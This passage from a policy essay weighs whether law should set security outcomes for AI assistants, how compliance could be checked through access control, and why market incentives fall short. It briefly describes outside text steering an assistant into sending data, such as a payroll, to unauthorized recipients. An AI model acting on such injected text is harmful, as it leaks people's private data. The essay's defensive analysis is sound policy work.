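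Supporters of regulation can reply that a rule may specify an outcome and leave the method open. For example, a law could require that an outsider's text never cause an assistant to send data to anyone not allowed to read it. One company might comply with labels, another with a fixed list of recipients and files, and a third by removing the sending tool. The Cyber Resilience Act mostly takes this approach and leaves the detail to technical standards, which experts can revise more easily than a law.

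This reply answers the objection about writing today's patterns into law, but only part of the objection about immature methods. Somebody still has to verify the outcome, and a test with no successful attacks can't prove that an assistant is secure. An inspector would also need to check which software enforces the limit and whether every tool call passes through it. These checks are possible now because they concern access control in ordinary software, not a model's behaviour.

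CISA's pledge suggests that leaving security entirely to the market has not worked well. Resilient Cyber's *Secure-by-Design (and Demand)*, a practitioner's newsletter, doubts that suppliers will invest voluntarily when security reduces profit, though it notes that insecurity also loses them money and customers' trust. If the mail assistant leaked a payroll, the employer and its staff would bear much of the harm, so the product company has less reason than they do to prevent a leak.

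The case for requiring a practice is strongest when it is already well understood, as least privilege, refusal by default and complete logs are. Saltzer and Schroeder described the first two in 1975, so a law that requires them would not tie builders to a recent AI technique. A rule about who may receive data would be harder to apply, because many companies have never recorded which customers may read which files.
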